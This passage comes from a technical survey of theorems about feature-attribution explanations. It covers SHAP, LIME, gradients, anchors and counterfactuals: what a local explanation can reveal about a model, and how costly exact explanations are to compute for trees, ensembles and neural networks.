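The eight attribution methods that Han and colleagues unify, SHAP among them, differ in how they alter the input and in what the linear surrogate g has to match. Han and colleagues call the common framework local function approximation:

| Method | How it alters the input | What g has to match |
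|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | adds random noise | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | adds random noise | slopes |
| Vanilla Gradients | adds vanishingly small noise | slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | multiplies the input by a random factor between 0 and 1 | slopes |
| Gradient × Input | multiplies the input by a factor very close to 1 | slopes |
| LIME | switches off random sets of features, favouring small changes | outputs |
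| KernelSHAP | switches off random sets of features, with Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | switches off one feature at a time | changes in output |

Two methods can therefore disagree about the same prediction without either being wrong, since they approximate the model on different inputs. Some choices of inputs also miss effects that others detect. For example, f(x) = sin(2πx) is 0 at both x = 1 and x = 0, so a method that switches the feature off by setting it to zero measures no effect at x = 1, while Vanilla Gradients gives a slope of 2π there.

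Bordt and von Luxburg object to describing Shapley values as local approximations, because the values don't depend on how the model behaves close to x. The description is partly justified, since KernelSHAP fits a linear function to altered inputs, but an input with half its features switched off may be very far from the original. "Neighbourhood" in this framework means only the set of inputs the method uses.

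Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose the explanation of a model f must come from a class G of simple functions. Each function in G has a largest error over all possible inputs, and d(f, G) is the smallest of these largest errors. However accurate an explanation g is on one neighbourhood of x, there is another neighbourhood on which its largest error is at least d(f, G).

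The proof uses the input where g is most wrong. The error there is at least d(f, G), because no function in G has a worst error smaller than that. The second neighbourhood is the straight line from x to that input. In the two-feature model, d(f, G) is 2 if G contains all linear functions and the error is the absolute difference. The four inputs are the corners of a square. For any linear function, adding the signed errors around the square with alternating signs gives 8, so at least one error must be 2 or larger in absolute value. The formula 4x₁ + 3x₂ is exact at (1, 1) but wrong by 4 at (−1, −1).

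The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because the bad neighbourhood can extend far from x, to inputs nobody cares about, and the theorem gives no error for the neighbourhood one chose. If f belongs to G, then d(f, G) is zero and the theorem rules out nothing. In practice, the theorem is a reason to name the inputs an explanation should cover before asking which explanation is best. Han and colleagues tested the methods on a small network that predicts life expectancy and, like Picard and colleagues, found that the ranking depended on whether the test replaced features with zeros or added noise to them.

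### One formula for all inputs or an exact one for each

*Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that explain a prediction by removing features, such as LIME and SHAP, and considers three properties. An explanation is interpretable if it belongs to a chosen class of simple functions. It is efficient if it exactly matches the model's output at the input it explains. A method is consistent if it gives the same explanation function for every input, including versions of the original input with features removed.

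A system that recommends insulin doses illustrates inconsistency. For a patient with three positive test results, A, B and C, the system recommends 4 units, attributing 1 to A, 1 to B and 2 to C. The doctor infers that without C the dose would be 2 units. But for a patient with only A and B, the system recommends 3 units and attributes 1.5 to each.

Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can have all three properties when the model f is outside the simple class. If the method is consistent, it explains every input with a single function g. If it is also efficient, g equals f at every input. This is a contradiction, because g is in the simple class and f is not.

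Like Rao's complexity gap theorem, this guarantees an error on only one input, and the error might be tiny. The two-feature model shows what the choice involves when the interaction is strong. Its Shapley values at each input correspond to the formula

(3 + x₂)·x₁ + (2 + x₁)·x₂

with the brackets evaluated at the input being explained and then treated as fixed coefficients. This gives four different formulas for the four inputs: 4x₁ + 3x₂, 4x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ + 3x₂ and 2x₁ + x₂. Each is exact at its own input. The average of the four is 3x₁ + 2x₂, which serves for all inputs but is wrong by 2 at each of them.

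Zhang and colleagues also prove a quantitative version. If one divides the inputs into regions and gives each region its own explanation, the total error plus the total difference between these explanations and their average is at least as large as the error of the best single explanation. Using more explanations can therefore reduce the error only if they differ from one another. This may be acceptable for an applicant who wants to know about one decision and may never see a second explanation, but a doctor who compares patients will notice when the weights change.

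### Rules and decision trees

Rules can describe some interactions that sums cannot. For example, a decision tree with eleven leaves exactly reproduces the model that returns 1 only when all ten features are +1. The tree checks the features one at a time and stops at the first −1.

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask when a yes-or-no model has an accurate tree of limited depth. One first chooses the questions that the tree may ask, such as whether a feature exceeds some threshold. The error of the tree is the probability that it disagrees with the model on an input from the data. The questions must come from a family of finite VC dimension, which means that there is a largest number of inputs that single questions from the family can split into "yes" and "no" in every possible way. Exactly one of three cases then holds:

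- For some data distribution, no tree made from these questions comes arbitrarily close to the model.
- Trees come as close as one likes for every distribution, but no limit on depth that depends only on the accuracy works for all distributions.
- A single fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every accuracy.

Bressan and colleagues illustrate the cases with a model that outputs "yes" for points inside a circle. A tree that can split only on the horizontal coordinate cannot distinguish a point inside the circle from one directly above it and outside. If the tree can split along any straight line, it can approximate the circle with a polygon. But the polygon needs more sides the more closely the data cluster around the circle's edge, so no fixed depth is enough for every dataset.

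A gap in the data around the edge changes this. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and no data lie between 1 and 1.1 from the centre. An octagon fits in the gap, so a tree with eight questions makes no errors, wherever else the data lie. If the gap is only 0.01 wide, the polygon needs 23 sides.

Surprisingly, there is no case between the second and third, such as a model whose trees must grow slowly as the permitted error shrinks. The proof starts from the weak requirement that trees of some fixed depth k do better than a coin toss, by a fixed margin, on every distribution. If no depth meets this requirement, there is a hard distribution for each depth, and for any proposed limit on tree depth, a suitable mixture of these distributions requires deeper trees.

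If some depth k does meet it, then by the minimax theorem from game theory, any finite set of inputs has a weighted collection of such trees in which a clear majority is right on every input. A limited number r of these trees is enough to keep the majority correct. Placing copies of the second tree at the leaves of the first, copies of the third at the leaves of those, and so on produces one tree that combines all their votes. Its depth is at most r·k, and neither r nor k depends on the accuracy. Bressan and colleagues then use the finite VC dimension to extend the result from finite sets to whole distributions.

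A tree of fixed depth can still be too deep to read. For example, combining the votes of 101 trees of depth 5 may produce a single tree of depth 505. The result also concerns only whether a suitable tree exists. Bressan and colleagues leave open how much data or computation is needed to find one. The right tree may also change with the distribution and the accuracy, even though the limit on depth does not.

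The theorem is not very informative for a model with finitely many yes-or-no features, because a tree that splits on every feature is always exact. The product of ten ±1 features therefore falls into the third case, with a depth of 10. But that tree has 1,024 leaves, one for each input, and every shallower tree is right on only half of the inputs, because a single feature it has not split on can still reverse the sign of the product.

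A function that is simple to write as a sum can also require a very large tree. An additive score with a cut-off reproduces the majority function of 20 yes-or-no features by counting the "yes" features and checking whether there are more than 10. A tree that tests one feature at a time needs at least 167,960 "yes" leaves to reproduce the same function exactly. A path can end in a "yes" leaf only after 11 features have tested "yes", so the 167,960 inputs with exactly 11 "yes" features must all reach different leaves. Whether a short explanation exists therefore depends on the form of explanation as well as on the model.

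### Adding interaction terms

Bordt and von Luxburg define a series of explanations that extend additive ones to include interactions between features. An explanation of order 1 gives the ordinary Shapley values, one of order 2 adds a number for each pair of features, and one of order d, where d is the number of features, covers every possible group. They prove that an explanation of order n recovers a model's effects exactly if the model has no interactions of more than n features. The result holds if the features are independent or if the method averages over unknown features without regard to the known ones.

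If the order is too low, the missing interactions appear as lower-order effects that the model doesn't have. For the model 2x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), an explanation of order 2 gives 1 to each of the three pairs and −1/3 to each single feature. These values add up to the correct output of 2, but the model has none of these six effects.

Zhang and colleagues tested several explanation methods on polynomials with three features. For a polynomial with pairwise interaction terms, SHAP matched the output at only one of the eight inputs, the one it was explaining, and LIME matched it at none. Most methods that include interaction terms matched the output at all eight, but the Shapley interaction index matched it at none, so these terms help only if the method calculates the right coefficients for them.

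The number of terms is a greater obstacle. A model with 50 features has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, so a full explanation of order 3 contains 20,875 numbers, including the 50 single-feature effects. That is too many for a person to read as reasons for one decision. With 1,000 features there are about 166 million triples.

An explanation with many interaction terms may still capture little of a model. For the ten-feature model that returns 1 only when every feature is +1, adding all 45 pairs and all 120 triples to the best additive explanation raises R² from 0.01 to only 0.17. Any function of ±1 features is a weighted sum of products of those features. Zhang and colleagues prove that if two functions differ on a fraction p of the inputs, their weights differ for at least 1/p products. The ten-feature model differs from zero on one input in 1,024, so all 1,024 of its weights are non-zero,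 which is why the pairs and triples add so little. A model that departs from a simple formula only in rare cases is therefore especially hard to describe with such terms.

Interactions among more features are also harder to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tried to recover the interactions of checkerboard functions, whose output alternates between 0 and 1 like the squares of a chessboard. With up to a million samples, they could measure an interaction of three features precisely, but could only detect an interaction of seven. With small samples, their estimates included lower-order effects that did not exist.

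Explanations with interactions remain practical when only a few interactions matter and a method can find them without listing the rest. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes such a search for language models. In its example, a film review contains the words "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-feature methods attribute positive sentiment to "never" and "fails" separately, while SPEX identifies the pair "never fails" as the cause. Methods that list every interaction become impractical at about 20 features, but SPEX can handle about 1,000.

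SPEX deletes chosen combinations of words and observes how the model's output changes. It chooses the combinations using an error-correcting code, a tool engineers use to recover messages sent over noisy channels. SPEX uses the code to recover the list of features in an important interaction. With Kang and colleagues' settings, an input of 1,000 features takes roughly 38,000 runs of the model. The method relies on the model having few important interactions. Kang and colleagues' experiments support this assumption, but no theorem guarantees that it holds for a new model.

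The number of terms also depends on how one encodes the features. If each feature is 1 or 0 instead of +1 or −1, the ten-feature model is a single term, the product of all ten features. Kang and colleagues chose products of ±1 features because an earlier method based on products of 0-or-1 features amplified noise and failed in practice.

A model with many high-order interactions can still have a simple explanation of another kind. Bordt and von Luxburg give the example of nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a new case according to the most similar cases in their training data. They found very strong interactions in these classifiers, yet stating the rule and showing the few cases that determined the answer explains a prediction completely.

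## Proofs about what one local explanation reveals

People usually want an explanation to tell them about more than the input it describes. An applicant who learns why a bank refused her wants to know what a higher income would change, and a doctor who sees which measurements raised a patient's risk wants to know what treating them would do. Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation of a single prediction supports any conclusion of this kind, even if the algorithm computes it exactly and the bank is not trying to mislead. Complexity here means the roughness or tree depth allowed across all the functions the recipient considers possible, not the complexity of the bank's own model.

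### What remains possible after an explanation

Let F be the set of functions that the recipient considers possible, such as all decision trees or all straight lines. The prediction f(x₀) at the input x₀ narrows F to F_predict, the functions g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀). The explanation narrows it further to F_explain, the functions in F_predict that also fit the explanation at x₀.

Günther and colleagues then draw n inputs at random from the data and consider the lists of n outputs that a function could give for them. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability over the sample, F_predict allows a list that F_explain does not. It is uninformative if, with probability 1, F_explain allows every list that F_predict allows.

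Suppose the recipient knows that f is a straight line and that f(1) = 3. The output at x = 4 could still be any number. If the explanation gives the slope as 2, then f(x) must be 2x + 1, so the output at x = 4 must be 9.

Checking that F_explain is smaller than F_predict is not enough, because it can be smaller even when the recipient learns nothing useful from the explanation. A decision tree's output is flat between jumps, so its slope is zero at almost every input. A reported slope of zero at x₀ therefore excludes only trees that jump exactly there, and moving such a jump very slightly to one side gives a tree that is not excluded and has the same outputs on the whole sample.

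An explanation can also be faithful without being informative. Repeating the prediction as its own explanation is perfectly faithful but rules out no functions beyond those the prediction already rules out. The slope also adds nothing if the recipient already knew it, for example because every function in F is a line with slope 1.

### Gradients

The gradient is the list of slopes of f at x₀, one for each feature. It determines a linear function completely, but it becomes uninformative as soon as tiny wiggles are possible. Suppose the recipient knows only that f stays within 0.002 of some straight line. One candidate is

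4 − x + 0.001·sin(3000(x − 1))

This function returns 3 at x = 1, and its slope there is −1 + 3 = 2, so it fits both the prediction and the explanation. Yet it stays within 0.001 of the falling line 4 − x everywhere, so its output at x = 4 is close to 0 instead of 9.

The general proof starts with any function g in F_predict and any random sample. With probability 1, no sampled input equals x₀, so some region around x₀ contains none of them. The proof then replaces g with f very close to x₀, keeps g unchanged outside the region, and joins the two smoothly in between. The resulting function has the gradient of f at x₀ and the outputs of g on the whole sample, so the explanation does not rule out any outputs that a function in F_predict could have on the sample.

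Gradients remain uninformative even when the steepness of f is limited, because a curve whose slope can't exceed 3 can still change its slope from −1 to 2 and back over an arbitrarily short interval. They are also uninformative for the set of all polynomials, because a polynomial of high enough degree can pass through any finite number of points and have any chosen slope at x₀.

Explanations that report the output and slope at a point x₀ become informative if the recipient also knows a limit on how fast the slope can change. If the slope changes by at most β per unit of distance, a straight-line prediction from x₀ is off by at most βt²/2 at distance t. With a slope of 2 and β = 1, the output half a unit uphill from x₀ is between 0.875 and 1.125 higher than at x₀. With β = 100, the bound guarantees a rise only for distances below 0.04. Günther and colleagues count both cases as informative,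 since their definition does not measure how much an explanation reveals.

### SHAP values of trees and additive models

A gradient depends only on the immediate surroundings of x₀, but SHAP values also depend on inputs far away. They sum to the difference between f(x₀) and the average output, so a recipient who has them and the prediction can work out that average. (Günther and colleagues use the version of SHAP that averages over unknown features without regard to the known ones.)

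For small trees, the model's average output rules out some behaviour. Suppose a model has one feature, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and returns 0 at x₀ = 0.3 with a SHAP value of −0.5. Its average output is 0.5. If the model is a tree with a single split, it cannot return 1 at 0.4, because the split would have to lie between 0.3 and 0.4, the output would be 1 everywhere above it, and the average would be at least 0.6. The prediction at x₀ alone does not rule this out. A tree with two splits can return 1 at 0.4 and still average 0.5, by switching to 1 at 0.35 and back to 0 at 0.85.

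Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for trees up to any fixed depth K. Some samples require all 2ᴷ leaves that a tree of depth K can have. The tree then has no spare leaf to adjust the average, so the SHAP values rule out certain outputs.

SHAP is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth. Apart from the overall average, each average used to compute the SHAP values holds some features fixed at their values in x₀, so it depends only on inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x₀. If the features are continuous, a random sample contains no such input. One can therefore change f inside a small box around each sampled input, keeping the boxes away from all inputs that share a value with x₀. Inside each box, the new tree returns the output of some other function g from F_predict. Changing the output in one more box restores the overall average. The new tree then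 has the same SHAP values as f and the same outputs as g on the sample.

The theorem does not account for one extreme case. If outputs cannot exceed 1 and the SHAP values imply an average of exactly 1, the model must return 1 almost everywhere. More importantly, the theorem applies only to continuous features. Many features in a loan file are yes-or-no answers or small counts, and applicants often have the same values. The earlier model 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₁x₂ has only four possible inputs, and its Shapley values at (1, 1) sum to the output, 7. A recipient who knows nothing else about the model can therefore infer that the average output is 0 and that the outputs at the other three inputs sum to −7.

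Correlated features can make SHAP uninformative even for simple functions. Günther and colleagues consider two features that are always equal and a model that is constant on each square of a grid and averages zero. Some of the averages SHAP uses involve combinations of unequal values, which never occur in the data. Changing the model's outputs for these combinations can produce the required SHAP values without affecting its behaviour on any real case.

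SHAP is uninformative even for additive models if each component may be a tree of unlimited depth. Additive models should be the easiest case for SHAP because they have no interactions to divide among the features. For a sum of single-feature effects fⱼ, the SHAP value of feature j is exactly fⱼ at x₀ minus the average of fⱼ, so SHAP recovers every component correctly.

In an additive model, a single SHAP explanation recovers only one point on each feature's effect curve. Suppose income has a SHAP value of −0.2 for an applicant who earns $40,000. The effect of that income is then exactly 0.2 below the average effect, but at $40,500 the effect could be 0.3 above the average. The SHAP values don't support the assumption, which most readers would make, that similar incomes have similar effects.

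Explaining more predictions doesn't solve the problem. A thousand explained applicants give a thousand points on each curve, but the curve can still take any shape between them. Günther and colleagues prove that their negative results for gradients, SHAP and counterfactuals hold for any finite number of explanations. Yet people often average SHAP values over many cases to understand a model as a whole.

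### Rules with exceptions

An anchor is an if-then rule whose conditions x₀ meets, such as "if income is above $50,000 and there are no late payments, the model approves". Its precision is the share of inputs meeting those conditions that the model gives the same label as x₀.

A perfect anchor, with a precision of 100%, is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, because it gives the label of every input in a region. An imperfect anchor is informative if the recipient knows a limit on the tree's depth, but not otherwise. With a precision of 99%, 1% of the region may have the other label, and a deep enough tree can put these exceptions anywhere in the region, including in tiny boxes around any finite list of sampled inputs.

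This negative result covers only conclusions that hold with certainty. If the model is fixed and someone then draws an applicant at random from those who satisfy the rule, the chance of approval is 99%, and the chance that ten such applicants are all exceptions is 10⁻²⁰. Most people would call that useful information. The definition doesn't count it because, whichever ten applicants are drawn, F_explain contains a function for which all ten are exceptions. Günther and colleagues leave for future research an extension to conclusions that hold with high probability. Such an extension would help an auditor who samples cases at random more than an applicant who asks about her own case, because her case is not a random draw.

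Two overlapping imperfect anchors can be informative together. Suppose a rule covers 200 of every 1,000 applicants with a precision of 75%, so it has 50 exceptions. A narrower rule within it covers 100 of those 200 with a precision of 50%, so it also has 50 exceptions. All the exceptions to the broader rule must then satisfy the narrower one, and the other 100 applicants the broader rule covers all get the same label.

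### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives an input that the model labels differently from the original, as in "with $5,000 more income, the model would have approved you". A weak counterfactual can be any such input, while a strong one must be the closest to the original.

Weak counterfactuals are uninformative for trees of unlimited depth and for continuous or differentiable functions, because the label at one point need not hold anywhere else. For example, an applicant who returns with $5,500 more might be refused again. Weak counterfactuals are informative for trees of limited depth, though perhaps only barely, since a tree of depth 10 has up to 1,024 leaves and a counterfactual accounts for only one of them.

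A weak counterfactual is informative for functions with limited steepness if the explanation includes the model's score at that point. Suppose a positive score means approval, the score at the counterfactual is 0.2, and the score changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. Then every input less than 0.1 away from the counterfactual is also approved.

A strong counterfactual is informative even without any such limit. If the nearest approved input is 0.3 away, the model rejects every input closer to x₀. However, practical algorithms use rules of thumb and cannot guarantee finding the nearest approved input. Searching for the smallest change to one feature at a time does not guarantee it either, because this examines only the lines through x₀ along which a single feature varies. With continuous features, a random sample never falls on these lines.

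### Attributions and the direction of change

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, start from specific questions about a model, such as whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the model's output. They study attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the difference between the output and a reference value, such as the average output. It is linear if adding two models together adds their attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

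For a feature uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the functions x and 1 − x both equal 0.5 at x = 0.5 and both average 0.5. Both therefore have a SHAP value of 0 at that point, although one function rises and the other falls. For a nonzero SHAP value, at least one function in such a pair must bend. The two functions have the same value at the explained input x₀, where one rises and the other falls, and adjusting their outputs farther away gives them the same average.

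Anyone who answers from the attribution alone must give the same answer for both functions, so a fixed answer is right for one and wrong for the other. If the answer is random, the chances of being right about the rising function and about the falling one add up to 1, as they do for a coin toss. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for moderately rich sets of functions, including those that neural networks can compute. They extend the result to finding spurious features and to recourse, which means telling people what change would reverse a decision.

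*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes these counterexamples as complex functions with many linear pieces and presents its own theorem as more surprising. The theorem shows that attributions to single features cannot model some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, so the paper proposes scoring groups of features. But simple functions, such as x and 1 − x, are sometimes enough for Bilodeau and colleagues' result too.

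Bilodeau and colleagues consider gradients more reliable than SHAP for questions about small changes. This is compatible with the result of Günther and colleagues, which concerns a different neighbourhood. If the slope at x₀ is positive, a small enough increase raises the output. How small depends on the model, and a recipient who knows nothing else about it cannot tell whether an extra $500 is small enough.

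Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering well-defined questions by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which can work better than many attribution methods. A bank can easily do this to find out what an extra $500 would change, but an applicant usually cannot unless the bank lets her query the model.

### Uncertainty near complicated boundaries

An explanation is either informative or not, but some explanations carry over to similar inputs better than others. Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022), in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, estimate how well explanations of classifiers carry over. In their example, two patients have similar cholesterol levels and sodium intake and get the same prediction. But the decision boundary, where the model switches from one class to the other, is so irregular near them that the most important feature is different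 for each patient.

The method samples points on the decision boundary and measures the distances between them along it. These distances equal the straight-line distances if the boundary is flat and are longer if it winds. The method treats the explanations of two inputs as less similar when the distances near those inputs are longer. It then estimates how uncertain a new input's explanation is with a Gaussian process, a statistical technique that interpolates between known values and gives a margin of error.

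Hill and colleagues prove that bending a flat part of the decision boundary lowers the estimated similarity. The theorem is about their formula for similarity, and they assume that the explanations behave the same way. In a test on German credit data, the average uncertainty fell from 2.67 to 0.25 as a penalty on the number of leaves made the model simpler. For a neural network that classifies small photographs, a penalty on the weights lowered it only from 0.029 to 0.028. These tests show that the uncertainty estimate usually responds to model complexity, but they don't show that explanations with high uncertainty are wrong more often.

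### Adding the missing information

Günther and colleagues' proofs use functions that change abruptly in tiny regions around chosen inputs. A trained model may be much smoother, and conclusions drawn from its explanations may then be correct, but they rely on an assumption of smoothness that the explanations don't establish. That assumption can be false. Günther and colleagues show a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, whose label changes very close to a counterfactual.

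Whether an explanation is informative depends on what the recipient knows about the model. If the bank's model is a tree of depth 3, its SHAP values are informative to an engineer who knows the depth but may be uninformative to an applicant who doesn't. Günther and colleagues therefore recommend giving recipients more information with the explanation, such as a limit on the depth of the tree or on how fast the slope changes.

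A limit on depth may be too loose to help. If a model combines 101 trees of depth 5, as in the earlier example, the depth limit for the equivalent single tree is 505. The excluded behaviour might then appear only in samples of around 2⁵⁰⁵ inputs, far more than any dataset contains.

The extra information can also be local. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient is informative if the explanation includes a radius r and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within a distance r of x₀. Elsewhere, the recipient needs to know only that the gradient is continuous and bounded. So a model that is very rough in some places can still have informative explanations in others.

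Someone has to establish that the local limit holds. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) address a similar problem in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, using only the model's outputs to look for the largest cube around x₀ in which an explanation meets a chosen standard, such as a minimum fidelity. They can test only some of the inputs, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty. Within the cube, one explanation can be reused for many similar cases, which saves computing a new one for each.

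## Proofs about the cost of computing exact explanations

Even a well-defined explanation may take too long to compute. In this section, an exact explanation is one that fully matches its own definition. It can still mispredict the model's output, as exact Shapley values do when features interact. Model complexity means the model's size, such as the number of features, leaves, layers or weights. Computational complexity is how fast the time needed to answer a question grows with that size.

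### The number of subsets

The formula for the Shapley value uses the output v(J) for every set J of known features. With 20 features there are 1,048,576 such sets, and with 30 there are about 1.07 billion. Each v(J) is usually an average over background examples, which are cases from the data that supply values for the unknown features. A model with 30 features and 100 background examples must be run 107 billion times. At a million runs per second this takes about 30 hours, and 40 features would take three and a half years.

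Sarpong and Commey consider exact computation generally infeasible above 20 features. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) found that standard software that goes through every set of features ran out of memory on neural networks with more than 20 features.

A linear model needs none of this work. Let f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, and suppose the method averages over unknown features without regard to the known ones. When feature i joins a set, its actual value xᵢ replaces its mean x̄ᵢ, so the output changes by wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) regardless of what else is in the set. The average over all orders is therefore the same number:

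φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)

If each missed payment adds 0.5 to a risk score, and an applicant has missed four payments when the average is one, the Shapley value of missed payments is 1.5. Explaining a score based on thirty features this way takes thirty such calculations instead of 107 billion model runs.

### Interpretability as computing time

Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how hard they are to solve. P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time, as with a completed sudoku. #P contains the problems of counting such proofs. A problem is hard for a class if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for everything in the class, and complete if it also belongs to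 the class. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, in which case no algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, turn this into a definition of interpretability. One kind of model is more interpretable than another, with respect to a given question, if the question belongs to a lower class for the first kind. They study classifiers with yes-or-no features and four questions that an applicant or a bank might ask. "Fast" below means polynomial time:

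| Question | Decision tree | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features reverse the decision? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular features settle the decision, whatever the others are? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Do any k or fewer of the applicant's features settle it? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If only some features are known, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

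The class coNP is like NP, except that "no" answers, rather than "yes" answers, can be checked quickly. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that an NP algorithm could solve if it also had instant answers to other NP problems. Researchers believe Σ₂ᵖ is larger than NP.

It is easy to determine whether changing at most k features can reverse a linear classifier's decision about an applicant. One ranks the features by how far changing each would push the score towards the threshold, and the first k are the best ones to change. For a tree, one counts how many of the applicant's features would have to change to reach each leaf with the opposite decision. A neural network can imitate any logical formula, so questions about networks can be as hard as questions about formulas. The standard example of an NP-complete problem is whether any input makes a formula true.

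Whether trees or linear classifiers are easier depends on the question. The path an applicant takes through a tree is always a valid reason for the decision, but it may not be the shortest. Suppose a tree tests income first and then, on both branches, decides only by whether the applicant has late payments. The path includes both features, but the late-payment test alone is enough to explain the decision. Finding the shortest reason is NP-complete even for a single tree.

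Counting is the hard question for linear classifiers. If a bank approves everyone with at least 600 points, counting the combinations of answers that reach 600 is a version of the knapsack problem. When the points are small whole numbers, a faster method is to go through the features in turn and record how many combinations give each possible total. With 30 features worth up to 100 points each, the total can take at most 3,001 values, so about 90,000 additions replace checking a billion combinations. Barceló and colleagues also show that a fast algorithm can approximate the count closely for any weights. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can do this for neural networks.

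The definition measures time relative to the size of the model, so a tree with a million leaves is as "interpretable" as one with ten, even though explaining it can take much longer. The majority function of 20 features, for example, is short as a linear classifier but needs an enormous tree, and an algorithm that is fast relative to the tree's size still has to go through every leaf. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that theirs is the definitive notion of interpretability, since most other notions refer to human understanding.

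### Deeper networks

All the questions that are hard for neural networks are already hard for networks with a few layers, so these complexity classes do not distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues look for a difference using parameterized complexity, the study of how running time depends on one part of the problem, a number k that is assumed to be small. For the first question in the table, k is the number of features one may change. With 1,000 features, there are about 166 million sets of three to try and about 10²³ sets of ten. The number of sets grows roughly as the number of features raised to the power k, and parameterized complexity is concerned with whether an algorithm can avoid an exponent that grows with k.

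On this finer scale they prove that the question is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. The result covers networks whose weights have few digits, and it relies on an unproved assumption that a certain series of complexity classes keeps growing. The question is already hard on this scale for 6 layers, and the theorem does not imply that adding a seventh makes it harder. The theorem also does not extend to every kind of explanation. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that finding a shortest reason is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer.

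### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP, an algorithm by Lundberg and colleagues, computes exact Shapley values for decision trees in polynomial time. This works because a tree can be written as a sum of terms, one per leaf, and the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the terms' Shapley values. One can therefore compute them for each leaf separately and add the results.

Let *x* be the applicant and *z* one background example. Filling in the unknown features of *x* from *z* gives a mixture of the two. If neither value of some feature passes the tests on the path to a given leaf, no mixture reaches that leaf, and the leaf contributes nothing. Otherwise, let *a* be the number of features on the path for which only the value from *x* passes, and *b* the number for which only the value from *z* passes. Both values pass for the remaining features, so a mixture reaches the leaf exactly when all *a* features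 come from *x* and all *b* features come from *z*.

This makes the average over all orders easy to compute. Each of the a features brings the mixture to the leaf only if it comes after the other a − 1 and before all of the b features, so its share of the leaf's value is (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)!. Each of the b features takes the mixture away from the leaf only if it comes after all of the a features and before the other b − 1, so its share is −a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)!. All other features get zero. With a = 2 and b = 1, the shares are 1/6, 1/6 and −1/3.

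Adding up the leaves' contributions and averaging over the background examples gives the exact Shapley values. For a tree with 1,024 leaves, ten tests per path and 100 background examples, this takes about a million steps, and features the tree never tests don't add to that number.

The shortcut works only if the average fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones. If the average covers only values compatible with the known features, it can depend on features that the tree never tests, and the leaf-by-leaf argument fails. For example, knowing an applicant's occupation changes the likely income, and so changes the average output of a tree that tests only income. Another version of TreeSHAP weights each branch by the share of training examples that took it. This version needs no background examples but can give different values.

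### Ensembles that vote

TreeSHAP also works for boosted trees, whose score is the sum of many trees, because it can explain each tree separately and add the results. This method fails when an ensemble combines its trees by voting and the explanation is of the vote's outcome. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) prove that computing Shapley values for such an ensemble is #P-hard, even if every tree is tiny.

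Some questions that are easy to answer for a single linear classifier become hard for an ensemble of two. Suppose one classifier votes "yes" if an applicant's points total at least 600, and the other if they total at most 600. An ensemble that requires both votes approves only totals of exactly 600. Deciding whether some combination of answers gives an exact total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete when the points can be very large numbers. For a single linear classifier, it is enough to find the highest or lowest total. If the points are small whole numbers, recording the possible totals solves the problem for two classifiers, but Bassan and colleagues prove that counting and the computation of Shapley values remain hard for ensembles of many linear classifiers even then.

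Exact explanations are easier to compute for ensembles of only a few trees. Picking one leaf from each tree gives a region in which all the votes are fixed, so k trees with m leaves each have at most mᵏ regions. Three trees with 1,024 leaves each have up to 1.07 billion regions, which is manageable. With the same total number of leaves, 96 trees with 32 leaves each have up to 2⁴⁸⁰. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter. This advice concerns only computing time, so a reader may still prefer the shallow trees.

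### Additive models

Additive models have no interactions, only a curve for each feature, so one might expect every question about them to be easy. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, find that this depends on the question, the curves and the values that the features can take:

| Question | A few listed values per feature, any curves | Continuous features, smooth curves | Continuous features, curves computed by neural networks |
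|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the decision | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Shortest reason for the decision | fast | fast | coNP-hard |
| Shapley values of the score | fast | fast | #P-complete |
| Shapley values of the yes-or-no decision | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Whether a feature can ever affect the decision | coNP-complete | fast | coNP-complete |

The score has no interactions between features, so an algorithm can compute each feature's Shapley value from that feature's curve alone. This method doesn't work once a threshold turns the score into a decision, because the threshold introduces interactions: near it, whether one feature changes the decision depends on all the others. Explaining the difference between two scores is therefore computationally easier for a bank than explaining an approval.

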